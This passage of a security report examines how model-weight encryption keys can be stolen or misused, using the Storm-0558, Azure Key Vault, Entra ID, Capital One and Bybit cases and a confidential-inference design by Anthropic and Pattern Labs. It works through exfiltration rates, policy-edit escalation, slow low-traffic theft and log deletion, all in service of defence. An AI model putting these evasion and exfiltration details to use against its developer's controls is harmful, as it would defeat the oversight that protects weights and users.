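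This flaw and the stolen key together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. Another design flaw let the group use one token to obtain new ones. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection. The key could also have given the group access to other applications that accepted it, although Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for email.

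### Forty-six hypotheses and a correction

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key and assigned teams to investigate them. One was that an insider had stolen the key during its creation, and another was that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. When the Board finished its review nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating and could not say how or when the key had been stolen.

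Microsoft had sounded much more certain in September 2023. It said a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to find faults. According to this account, the dump contained the key by mistake, and staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation, but said it had no specific evidence of the theft because of its log retention policies.

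On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes had let the key leave the secure signing environment, and that Storm-0558 had then reached it through an engineer's account. That is plausible because the group broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021 and looked for information about identity systems there. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the stolen key.

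Microsoft admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but took another four months to tell the public. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge their own risk. In April 2025, Microsoft was still writing about the attack methods that "we suspect the actor used".

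The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is active and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft's services accepted the 2016 key until June 2023, so the rule would have required the company to keep the earliest logs for about nine years.

### Revoking the key

Accounts of the revocation differ slightly. The Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, but it also writes that Microsoft discovered the key's role on June 26. The dates from Microsoft are easier to reconcile with that discovery:

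- On June 26, it stopped the group from renewing its tokens.
- On June 27, it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from the web version of its business email.
- On June 29, it finished replacing the key and revoked every other consumer signing key that had been valid during the attack.
- On July 3, it blocked the use of previously issued tokens for the affected consumer accounts.

After the key was revoked, Storm-0558 tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The revoked key also helped the investigation, because Microsoft's systems no longer signed with it and any new signature had to come from the attackers.

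Microsoft could end the forged access because a signing key is useful only while someone else trusts its signatures. The group's copy still produced mathematically valid signatures, but Microsoft controlled the servers that checked them.

### Moving the signing keys into HSMs

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in November 2023. Microsoft's *Secure Identities* describes the plans for signing keys. In 2016, an engineer would generate a key from a secure workstation and copy the private half into encrypted storage. Under the new plan, automated systems would generate the keys without anyone handling them, HSMs would store them, and Microsoft would replace every key at least every four weeks.

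In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for its consumer and business identity systems to Azure Managed HSM. It said it used the service to "generate, store, and automatically rotate" the keys, as quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Signing is not on that list, which may explain why Microsoft also wanted to protect the keys in memory.

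An HSM completely protects a key from the computers around it only if every operation with the key happens inside the device. Microsoft has more than a billion customers, and sending every login token to a central HSM for signing could be slow. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at some scales, but it still wanted providers to isolate their keys and release them as little as possible. In 2026, Microsoft named scaling and performance as weaknesses of central, networked HSMs. If a signing service instead keeps a working copy of the key in its own memory, an intruder on that machine may be able to read the key, or it may end up in a crash dump.

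Microsoft planned to run its signing processes under confidential computing so that nobody could take keys from their memory. It would hardly need this protection if keys never left the HSMs, though *Secure Identities* does not say outright that they do. Microsoft also planned to prevent backups and automatic crash dumps of the key management systems. Model weights raise the same problem, because a data key has to leave the KMS before a machine can decrypt them. To address this, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have designed a system around attested key release.

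By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the business one. In November 2025, it reported that about 95% of the business system's signing virtual machines had moved. Neither the public summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) nor the accompanying blog post, *Securing our future* (2026), gives a new figure for signing keys. The summary gives only totals for the whole initiative: three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress.

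### What an HSM would have changed

Whether an HSM would have stopped the theft depends on how the key was stolen. If someone copied the key while an engineer was creating or moving it, an HSM that generated the key internally and never exported it would have prevented the theft. If the key leaked from the signing service's memory, storing the original in an HSM would not have helped unless the signing also took place inside the HSM or the memory had its own protection. If an attacker had used a quantum computer to calculate the private key from the public one, no storage device would have helped.

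Storm-0558 had its own copy of the key, so it could sign tokens offline. If the group took the key during the 2021 intrusion, it could still use that copy two years later. Had the key been confined to an HSM, the group could have misused it only while it had access to Microsoft's signing environment.

Microsoft goes too far when it writes in *Secure Identities* that HSMs validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 3 make access to stored keys "impossible". The ProtectServer had the same validation when Ledger's researchers extracted its keys.

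An HSM would also not have fixed the validation flaw. The mail system checked signatures with a public key, outside any HSM, and would have accepted a consumer signature wherever the private key was stored. An HSM also does not retire old keys by itself, and can protect a key from 2016 as well as a new one. It can record requests to use a key, but those records are of little use to investigators if the company deletes them too soon or the thief took the key from somewhere else.

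Microsoft's overview of the initiative lists hardware protection and key rotation separately from checking tokens and limiting the access each key gives. By November 2025, Microsoft's standard libraries were checking more than 94% of the business system's tokens within the company, and it had adopted a two-year minimum for keeping security logs.

Other providers had defenses that would have worked even if an attacker had the signing key. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that, wherever possible, it records each login credential in a database when issuing it. A forged token then fails, even with a valid signature, because it has no entry. The Board noted that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system. Another defense is to give each customer a separate key, so that a stolen key exposes only that customer. Microsoft's single key could sign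 tokens for all its consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, for business accounts too.

### Why revocation cannot recall stolen weights

Even in this case, revocation did not recover the 60,000 State Department emails that Storm-0558 had already taken. It did stop the group from reading the new emails that officials wrote every day. A finished model does not grow this way, so a thief who copies it once has all of it.

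Suppose an intruder has the data key for the 2-terabyte model and access to the encrypted weights. Storm-0558 had 43 days between its first known access to email on May 15 and the block on June 27. Copying 2 terabytes in that time requires an average of about 4.3 megabits per second, roughly the speed of one high-definition video stream. If the developer replaced its keys every four weeks, the intruder would need about 6.6 megabits per second to finish before the next replacement. That is still slow by data center standards, so rotation at Microsoft's pace would not prevent the theft.

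Once the intruder has both the weights and the data key, the developer cannot revoke access, because decryption no longer involves the KMS. A database of issued credentials would not help either, because nobody would consult it. The theft would also be harder to discover, because a stolen model can run without contacting its developer, whereas each forged token had to pass through Microsoft's mail servers, where it left traces.

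Revoking an intruder's permission to use the KMS still helps if it happens before the KMS has unwrapped the data key for them. The intruder may already have copied the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but cannot read them without the KMS. Replacing a stolen top-level key also protects future models, provided that the developer encrypts them under new data keys. To protect an existing model, however, the KMS has to reject the first unauthorized request to unwrap its data key. It can do so only if the permission system around it works, and Azure's has not always worked.

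## Two Azure flaws in deciding who may use a key

In 2024 and 2025, researchers described two ways that someone without permission to use a key in Azure could have gained it. One relied on a role that Microsoft had said gave no access to keys. The other used a mistake in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, and would have worked against almost any customer. Neither involved a fault in an HSM, which would have carried out the requests because Azure had approved them.

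### The Key Vault Contributor role

Azure Key Vault stores cryptographic keys, certificates and secrets such as passwords. Microsoft offers a ready-made role, Key Vault Contributor, for staff who create and manage vaults. Until October 2024, it described the role as one that "does not allow you to access secrets, keys, or certificates".

Datadog Security Labs' *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024), from the research team of a cloud monitoring company, showed that this was true of only some vaults. A vault can use either of two permission systems. Under role-based access control (RBAC), Azure's general system, people's rights depend on the roles assigned to them. Under the older system, each vault has access policies, which list who may do what with its contents. Key Vault Contributors can edit a vault's settings, including its access policies.

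The researchers gave a test user the role and confirmed that the user could not read anything in a vault that used access policies. The user then added themselves to the list of permitted users and could read and change everything in the vault.

An attacker would need a vault on the older system and an account with this role, perhaps obtained by phishing a system administrator. Some other roles have the same permission, including Azure's general Contributor role and any custom role a customer has given it. Other researchers had already warned about a closely related permission, but had not connected it with Key Vault Contributor.

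### Why editing the policy amounts to using the key

Anyone who can edit a key's policy can give themselves permission to use the key. Suppose the policy for the 2-terabyte model's key lets three accounts unwrap the data key, and twelve other accounts can edit the policy. An attacker who takes over any of these fifteen accounts can get the data key, but an audit of the policy alone will find only three of them.

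The customer can set an alert for policy edits, but it may come too late if the weights are under a single data key. The intruder then needs only one request and can send it as soon as the edit takes effect. In their design for protecting weights, Anthropic and Pattern Labs warn about policy edits.

An intruder can get a secret from the vault in plaintext, but a key normally stays in the vault and the intruder can only use it there, which makes this a case of key misuse. Azure's ordinary vaults can hold HSM-protected keys, but the HSM does not prevent this misuse because it does not decide who is on the list. A developer that stored the data key itself as a secret would be worse off, since the intruder could copy it.

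### Microsoft's response

Datadog reported the finding on October 25, 2024. Six days later, Microsoft added a warning to its description of the role. On November 11, Microsoft closed the case, replying that the behavior "is not a vulnerability" because Key Vault Contributors can manage access policies. Datadog published its account on December 16.

The two companies agree on what the role can do but not on whether that is a flaw. Microsoft has a point, since somebody must be able to edit a vault's policies. But a customer who had read the old description could reasonably have given the role to people who were never supposed to have access to a key. It is also not quite fair to call the result a customer's misconfiguration. Until a 2026 version of Azure's management interface, vaults created through it used access policies by default, so a customer could end up with them without choosing them.

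Microsoft now advises customers to use RBAC, under which mainly two roles, Owner and User Access Administrator, can grant permissions. A Key Vault Contributor also can't switch a vault back to access policies, because that change requires the right to assign roles. With RBAC, fewer accounts can therefore give themselves access to a key, but an Owner still can.

Many vaults may stay on the older system for years. Microsoft made RBAC the default for new vaults from the 2026 version onward, but existing vaults keep their current system, and access policies remain "fully supported". Moving a vault is also risky because turning on RBAC cancels all of its access policies at once. If the customer has missed a role that some program needs, that program loses access. A model developer's machines could then be unable to load the model.

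Datadog reported no attacks that used this route. The nearest thing to a real case is a severe breach that Nallamilli (2025) described in a Microsoft blog post, *Protecting Your Azure Key Vault*. The vault belonged to "a global fintech company", was open to the public internet, and had access policies that gave excessive permissions. Nallamilli named neither the company nor a source, and the attackers seem to have used existing permissions without editing a policy.

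### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

Each organization that uses Microsoft's cloud has its own Entra ID tenant, a directory of its users, applications and administrators. The most powerful role in a tenant is Global Administrator. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, founder of the security company Outsider Security, found a way to act as any user in other organizations' tenants, including their Global Administrators.

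Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, traced the problem to two weaknesses. Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another. An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so a token from Mollema's test tenant also worked in other tenants. Storm-0558 had benefited from a similar oversight in Microsoft's mail system, but unlike Mollema, that group needed a stolen signing key.

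Mollema believes the flaw affected every tenant, except probably those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. He estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most tenants. This is a projection, because he had tried each of the steps only in tenants he was allowed to use.

An attacker could have read data without leaving a trace, because Microsoft did not log the issuing of these tokens and the older interface kept no record of what callers read. The readable data included users' personal details, security settings and any BitLocker recovery keys that an organization had stored in Entra ID. A recovery key unlocks an encrypted disk without the TPM, so an attacker who also had the disk could have read it even if the TPM worked perfectly.

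Changes to a tenant usually left a record, but it would have looked like the work of a genuine Global Administrator. Mollema noticed that these records, unusually, combined the administrator's account name with the name of a Microsoft service. He published a search that customers could use to look for such records.

### From the directory to the vaults

Mollema wrote that the flaw would have given full access to anything an organization kept in Azure, and Microsoft's documentation supports him. Roles in Entra ID do not by themselves give rights over Azure resources. But Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that lets Global Administrators make themselves User Access Administrators for all of an organization's subscriptions. That role can assign permissions for vaults under RBAC, so a customer who had followed Microsoft's advice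 after Datadog's finding would still have been exposed.

Managed HSM would probably not have helped either, because a Global Administrator can assign its administrator role, which can then be used to grant the right to use keys. Neither Mollema nor Microsoft has reported testing the flaw against a vault or an HSM, so this conclusion rests on the documented powers of a Global Administrator. It is fairly safe because Microsoft built each of those powers deliberately.

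When a Global Administrator takes these wider rights, Azure records it in a directory-level log, not in the standard activity log. The rights last until someone removes them, even if the person stops being a Global Administrator. Fixing the flaw would not have removed rights that an attacker had already acquired.

### The repair and the search for abuse

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. On August 6, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining such tokens for the older interface. It published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-55241 on September 4, and Mollema published his account on September 17. The Stack (2025), a technology news site, reported a severity score of 9 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the entry in the public register of security flaws, now lists the maximum score of 10.

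Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told The Stack that the company had corrected the faulty check and "found no evidence of abuse". Mollema reports the same finding, citing Microsoft's internal records. Customers cannot fully confirm it, because they had no logs of what anyone read through the older interface. Gallagher did not say what period the search covered. The period matters because, after the Storm-0558 theft, Microsoft's logs did not go back far enough to show how the key was stolen. The finding is more convincing for changes to tenants, which usually left records, than for reading data.

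### What customers could and could not repair

Customers could deal with the Contributor problem themselves, by moving vaults to RBAC or giving the role to fewer people. They could find the vaults at risk with an audit. The attacker also had to start with an account in the customer's organization.

Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) states that the Entra flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". Mollema points out that before the repair, no setting could have protected a particular tenant from the attack. Many organizations use Entra's Conditional Access rules to restrict where and how people log in, but those rules did not apply to the tokens used in the attack.

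Microsoft repaired the Entra flaw for everyone in three days, while the Contributor problem will persist in each affected vault until its owner acts. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how long the Entra flaw existed before Mollema found it. A developer worried about a capable state has to assume that other such flaws exist and that someone else may find them first. Its best defense is an arrangement in which even a Global Administrator cannot use the key.

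### Administering a key and using it, in three clouds

AWS, Microsoft and Google all separate permission to manage a key from permission to use it. This limits what ordinary administrators can do, but most of the standard arrangements fail if an attacker takes over the most powerful account.

| Arrangement | Who can manage the key but not use it | What a compromised top administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
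| AWS KMS, default policy | Key administrators, if the customer created the key in the web console | Grant themselves permission |
| AWS KMS, policy that omits the account | Anyone the customer names for that purpose | Try to take over an identity that the policy names |
| Azure vault with RBAC | Key Vault Contributors | Take the right to assign vault roles |
| Azure Managed HSM | Azure subscription administrators, who manage only the HSM itself | Assign the HSM's administrator role |
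| Google Cloud KMS | Cloud KMS Admins | Grant decryption rights in any project |
| Key held outside the cloud | The cloud's administrators | Send requests, which the outside system can refuse |

#### AWS

AWS separates key administrators from key users by default only for keys that a customer creates in its web console. If a program creates the key and supplies no policy, AWS applies a single-rule policy that gives the customer's account full access to the key and lets the account's administrators pass that access on to others.

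Key administrators can also give access without changing the key policy, by issuing what AWS calls a grant. If a customer's policies depend on the labels attached to keys, someone who can change the labels may be able to change who has access. A developer counting the people who could reach its weights would have to include both groups.

AWS does allow a stricter arrangement. According to AWS, even the root user, the most powerful identity in an account, needs explicit permission. A developer could therefore leave the account out of the policy and name one or two trusted identities. A compromised administrator could not then simply grant themselves access to the key, but they might still be able to reset a named user's password and log in as that user. The arrangement also raises the risk that the key becomes unmanageable, which is why AWS includes the account by default.

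#### Azure

Microsoft describes Managed HSM as hardware "that only you control", and the HSM does enforce its own list of roles. But it relies on Entra ID to identify callers, both for managing the HSM and for using its keys. Employees who leave therefore lose all access at once, but the list of roles protects the keys only if Entra ID identifies callers correctly.

Two of the HSM's own roles, Crypto Officer and Crypto Policy Administrator, need watching as well as the Global Administrator, because anyone who holds either one can make themselves a full administrator of the HSM.

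Microsoft also gives each customer a "security domain", a set of secrets needed to recover the HSM. The customer protects it with several keys kept offline, and recovery requires a minimum number of them, so one stolen account is not enough to rebuild the HSM elsewhere. Everyday decryption doesn't use the offline keys, so they protect against key extraction but not key misuse.

#### Google Cloud

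Google's Cloud KMS Admin role is supposed to exclude encryption and decryption. But according to Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles*, it includes the right to change who has access to a key, so an administrator can give themselves access. It also includes a permission to decrypt through other Google Cloud services. The Admin role is still safer than the broad "owner" role, which Google advises against because it combines managing keys with using them.

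Google recommends keeping keys in a separate project from the data they protect, so that a powerful role in the data's project gives no access to the keys. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* adds that customers can write "deny" rules that take decryption rights away from key managers, and can get an alert if one account can both manage keys and decrypt with them. These defenses are good against an intruder in a single project but weaker against an organization's top administrator, because a role granted for the whole organization applies to the keys in every project, and someone with enough authority can remove a deny rule.

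Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a newer service that gives a customer its own partitions on Google's HSMs. Several administrators must approve changes to the HSM, using control keys that the customer creates outside Google Cloud, so a thief with one administrator's cloud password could not make those changes. But Google describes group approval for sensitive administrative operations, not for each decryption. If 500 machines need the data key whenever they start, having several people approve every request would hardly be practical.

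### Keys held outside the cloud

All three providers also let customers keep the top-level key on equipment outside the provider's cloud, so that it never enters the cloud. When someone asks the KMS to decrypt a data key, the KMS forwards the request to the customer's system, which decrypts the data key and returns the result.

In AWS's *External key stores*, the data key is encrypted twice, once under a key in AWS's HSMs and once under the customer's outside key, so neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt it alone. The customer can cut the connection at any time, after which AWS can't decrypt anything more that depends on the outside key. Services that already hold a data key in memory can keep using it for a while. Similarly, a machine that had already loaded the 2-terabyte model would keep running it.

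Cutting the connection helps only if the developer notices the attack in time. A separate check on each request could stop even the first unauthorized one. AWS's *Control access to your external key store* explains that the customer's system may apply its own rules, independent of every policy in AWS. AWS sends the caller's identity and the requested operation with each request. A developer could configure its system to accept only the identity that its model-serving machines use. An administrator who added their own account to the AWS policy would then pass AWS's check but fail the developer's.

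These rules are optional. If the outside system approves whatever AWS forwards, an attacker in the control plane can use the key almost as easily as a key stored inside AWS. Google Cloud requires the customer to authorize a project in the outside system before that project can use a key. This stops requests from other projects but would not by itself distinguish an intruder in the authorized project from a legitimate user.

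AWS warns that for most customers the risk of outages and delays will outweigh the security benefits of these services. Microsoft says its version, which is in a restricted public preview, is about "meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security". Providers have a commercial interest in keeping keys on their own equipment, but the warnings are sensible for a company whose databases need keys all day.

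Microsoft's statement is too sweeping for a model developer. Each machine needs the data key only when it loads the model, so the network delay, which AWS advises keeping to 35 milliseconds or less, hardly matters. An outage of the outside system would prevent machines from starting but would not stop those already running. In return, the developer gets a second decision about who may use the key, which neither a rewritten cloud policy nor a compromised Global Administrator can overrule, provided that the outside system does not rely on the same administrators.

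The developer's outside system still depends on the cloud provider to identify the caller. If a flaw like CVE-2025-55241 let an attacker pass as the model-serving machines, the provider would forward the approved identity and the outside system would accept it. The same would happen if the attacker stole the credentials of one of those machines, even with no flaw in the provider's systems.

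## Capital One and Bybit: theft without extracting a key

An intruder who steals a legitimate machine's credentials doesn't need a flaw in an HSM or in a cloud's permission system. In 2019, a hacker used stolen credentials to copy the personal data of about 106 million people from Capital One, although the bank had encrypted the data. In 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its staff approved the transaction that made the theft possible. No public evidence shows that anyone copied a protected key in either case.

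### How the data left Capital One

The hacker, Paige Thompson, had worked as an engineer on AWS's storage service. More than two years after leaving, she scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to AWS customers for badly configured systems that would give her their credentials. According to the appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), she obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and stole data from at least 30 of them.

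Capital One's weak point was a web application firewall, a program that filters the traffic reaching a website. Martini (2019), the FBI agent who investigated the case, explained in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* that a configuration error let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. Thompson used the error to get the credentials of the firewall's role, an identity that a program uses to call other AWS services. With that role, she listed more than 700 storage folders and copied the contents of some to a server at her home.

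She hid her location behind anonymizing networks, but her requests used the credentials of an identity that was permitted to make them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) treated her use of those credentials as part of the fraud, because she implicitly presented herself as a legitimate user each time she sent a copy command. A jury convicted her in 2022.

Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reports that the firewall's role could list and read the files in any of the bank's folders, while Martini says only that it could read certain ones. AWS wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended", as quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. AWS had an interest in blaming its customer, but the evidence supports this claim, since a firewall has no obvious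 need to read credit card applications.

Capital One corrected the configuration and began scanning continuously for the same error. In November 2019, AWS released a new version of the service that gives machines their credentials, designed to make those credentials harder to steal through a misconfigured firewall.

### What the encryption did and did not stop

Capital One (2019) said that it encrypts its data as standard, but that in this case "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not explain how. Two common ways of encrypting files in AWS's storage service could have allowed this. In the first, the service manages the keys itself and decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. In the second, it uses envelope encryption with a key in the KMS, and the reader also needs permission to use that key. The firewall's role would have been enough to decrypt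 the data in the first case, and in the second if someone had given it both permissions.

People who sued over the breach described something similar. The investors' *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Minsky, 2020) alleged that Capital One's data was decrypted automatically for anyone with the bank's credentials. A consumer lawsuit, quoted in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, alleged that "one key unlocks both sets of doors—the firewall and the encryption". These are allegations, and Capital One's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020) repeats the investors' version only to argue that their case should be dismissed.

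A file that Thompson posted online provides better evidence. Martini reports that it contained three commands to obtain the role's credentials, list the folders and copy the data. There was no separate command to obtain a key or decrypt anything, which suggests that the data was decrypted automatically during copying. That would make this a case of key misuse, but the public record does not establish where Capital One kept its keys or whether an HSM protected them.

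Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud in about 2015. It also criticized the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its handling of alerts. None of the findings concerns encryption or keys. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the OCC announced a penalty of $80 million (OCC, 2020).

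#### The fields with a second key

Capital One also tokenized some of the most sensitive fields, mainly Social Security and account numbers. Tokenization replaces a value with a generated substitute, and the bank used a separate method and keys to recover the originals. It said the tokenized data remained protected and that the breach exposed fewer than 1% of its Social Security numbers.

That still left about 140,000 Social Security numbers of US credit card customers exposed, and Capital One found roughly 4,700 more in January 2021. Thompson also obtained about 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian social insurance numbers. According to a press report cited in Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the bank (Warren, 2019), some of the Social Security numbers were exposed because some small businesses had entered an owner's number where the form asked for an employer identification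 number, and the bank had not tokenized that field.

The tokenized fields are the best evidence in this case that separating keys can work. Thompson used one set of credentials to copy both the tokenized and the encrypted fields, but she could read only the encrypted ones. Encryption failed to protect them because the credentials that gave her access to the data could also decrypt it.

A developer cannot copy this arrangement exactly, because a model cannot run with a large part of its weights missing, whereas most programs that handle a credit card application don't need the applicant's Social Security number. The developer can still limit each identity to the keys of the model it serves, so that the identity serving a public model cannot decrypt an unreleased one. It may also be able to split a single model across several keys and identities. If the 2-terabyte model runs on groups of four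 machines, with a quarter of the weights on each, every quarter can have its own data key and its own identity. An intruder would then need to steal four identities to get the whole model.

### An identity that loads weights every day

Narrow permissions would have prevented most of the damage at Capital One, since the firewall did not need the data. Thompson took credentials from at least 200 organizations and copied data where the credentials allowed it, but only about 30 thefts are known. Stricter permissions may have protected some of the other organizations, or she may have found nothing there that she wanted.

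The machines that serve a model are harder to restrict because they have to read all of the weights. The developer can at least deny this access to every other identity, including those of firewalls, monitoring tools and backup programs. It can also have the KMS and the storage service reject the serving machines' credentials when a request comes from outside the developer's network. Thompson's requests came from outside, so a rule like this would probably have stopped her from copying the data directly. It would not stop an intruder working inside a serving machine, where the weights are already decrypted.

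#### Logs that nobody acted on

Capital One's logs recorded the theft. On March 22, 2019, the firewall's role listed the bank's storage folders, which it did not normally do. Some of the commands came from the Tor network, which people use to hide their location. The role also copied one file that it did not touch at any other time between January 1 and July 20.

Nobody at the bank acted on these signs for 117 days. On July 17, a stranger emailed Capital One about the file Thompson had posted, and the bank confirmed the breach two days later. The FBI arrested Thompson before the end of the month. The logs were very useful for establishing what had happened, but they did not prevent it. As Warren pointed out, the bank's internal controls appear never to have detected the breach.

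An intruder may also be able to change the logs. Thompson used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the appeals court found that she deleted the evidence from their logs. A developer should therefore send its logs to a separate account where the serving machines, and preferably the administrators who manage them, cannot delete anything.

Misuse by a serving machine would be harder to detect than a firewall suddenly listing 700 folders. The most useful warning would be a request that did not match the machine's state, such as a second request for the data key from a machine that had been running the model for a week. To notice this, the developer needs to give each machine its own identity. If all 500 machines share an identity, the developer sees only one more request among hundreds.

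#### What a quota can catch

Limiting the number of decryptions does little to protect weights encrypted under a single data key, because an intruder needs only one. If 500 machines each load the model once a day, a quota with 5% to spare for machines that crash and restart would allow 525 decryptions a day, and the intruder's could be one of the spare 25.

A limit on outgoing data is more promising, because the weights are large and a model's answers are small. Suppose each of the 500 machines generates 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about 4 bytes per token. Together they send 20 megabytes a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. An intruder who copied the 2-terabyte model in one day would more than double the traffic, which a simple alarm should catch.

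A patient intruder who spread the same theft over the 117 days that Thompson went unnoticed would be harder to spot, because traffic would rise by only 1%, or about 17 gigabytes a day. A limit on total traffic would have to be implausibly tight to catch this. The developer could do better by letting serving machines send data only to a gateway that passes on just the model's answers. An intruder would then have to disguise the weights as answers or take over the gateway as well.

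The Capital One case did not test such limits. The OCC did require the bank to develop ways to prevent and detect unauthorized transfers of sensitive information out of its systems, which implies that it considered the existing ones inadequate. Quotas give defenders more time, and their value depends on whether someone uses that time to investigate.

### Bybit: three approvals of a false request

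The Bybit thieves worked through the people who approved transfers rather than through a program. The exchange kept a large amount of ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on offline devices. Moving money out required approval from several people, each with a key on a separate hardware device. A web page from a company called Safe prepared each transaction and displayed it to these signers.

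On February 21, 2025, three signers approved what they believed was a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Bybit later said the attackers had disguised the signing page and altered the wallet's logic. The page displayed the expected transfer, but the signers' devices received a different transaction, which replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The attackers then emptied the wallet. In a public notice five days later, the FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

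All the devices had worked correctly, keeping their keys secret and signing only when their owners told them to. The signers had effectively approved a change to the rules about who could move the money, much like an edit to a key's policy in a cloud.

#### The part played by a cloud account

Bybit hired the security company Sygnia, which examined the three signers' computers. Sygnia traced the deception to malicious code that someone had added on February 19 to Safe's web page, which Safe kept in AWS storage. The code activated only for transactions from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, probably one the attackers used for testing, so Safe's other customers would have noticed nothing. Two minutes after the theft, someone replaced the altered page with a clean one. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

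Safe's investigation with Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, produced a consistent account. The hackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on February 4 and stole tokens from the developer's AWS login. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not stop them because the developer had already completed it. The hackers also deleted their malware and command history, which made the investigation harder.

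These findings were preliminary, and each company had an interest in showing that its own systems were sound. But Safe accepted, against its own interest, that the attack had come through its developer and its AWS account, so the central finding is fairly reliable.

The hackers were able to steal from Bybit's wallet by using the stolen AWS session to change a web page that the signers trusted. The session gave them no rights over the wallet and no access to its keys. An AI developer that listed everyone with permission to use its keys would miss this kind of account. The list would also have to include anyone who can change the software people use to approve requests.

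### Two-person approval of access to weights

Some AI developers require a second person to approve access to model weights, which protects well against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. If three reviewers each miss one bad request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page, so a false page that deceived one of them was likely to deceive the others.

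The same could happen with weights. An internal page could show an engineer's request to let a replacement machine load the 2-terabyte model, when the real request would let an intruder's account unwrap the data key. If two honest people read the page carefully and approved, the KMS would carry out a properly authorized change, and the log would contain both of their names.

To prevent this, each approver needs a separate device that reads the actual request and displays it in words, and the KMS must then carry out exactly the request that the approvers signed. Bybit's signers had hardware wallets with screens for this purpose, but for transactions like theirs the screens could show only technical data that most people cannot interpret. The case is strong evidence that approval without a readable, independent display is dangerous, but weaker evidence that such a display would have prevented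 the theft, since people who approve routine requests every day may stop reading them.

A model developer can check what it signs more easily than a cryptocurrency exchange can. An Ethereum transaction can contain almost any instruction to a program, while a request for weights could follow a fixed form that lists the model, the machine, the requester and the time access ends. A signing device can show all of that on a small screen and refuse to sign anything in another form.

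If the request also names the software that may receive the key, it will probably do so by a hash, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. An approver can't tell from the hash whether the software is safe, but they can compare it with one that a colleague has calculated independently from the reviewed source code, as long as the colleague's value doesn't reach them through the same internal page.

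The approvers' devices also need separate administration. If one account can install updates on both, an attacker who takes over that account can make both screens display the same false request.

Human approval can protect rare decisions, such as adding a new machine or changing a key's policy, but a developer will usually leave the daily loading of weights to software. A request made with a serving machine's stolen identity would then never reach a human approver.

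## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for releasing weight keys

If a KMS checks only the requester's identity, an intruder can use stolen credentials to unwrap a data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the KMS also checks which software is making the request and whether that software is running inside a TEE. An intruder who had only a serving machine's credentials would get no key. The design is weaker against an intruder who can change what the KMS accepts, and how much weaker depends on where the KMS runs.

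The paper is a reference design that sketches the parts of a system, gives principles for building them and lists the main risks. It does not describe how Anthropic serves its Claude models, and it is not a security review of any finished system. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the work as research that goes beyond the brief directions in a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organization. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

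The design covers only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals also need access to the weights, but the design doesn't cover them.

### An attacker who already controls the host

The threat model gives the attacker complete control of everything outside the TEE. That includes the network, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and the machine whose processor contains the TEE. Bédrune and Campana similarly treated the server around the ProtectServer HSM as hostile. The design also assumes that the model's owner, its users and the cloud provider do not trust one another, so each of them counts as a possible attacker.

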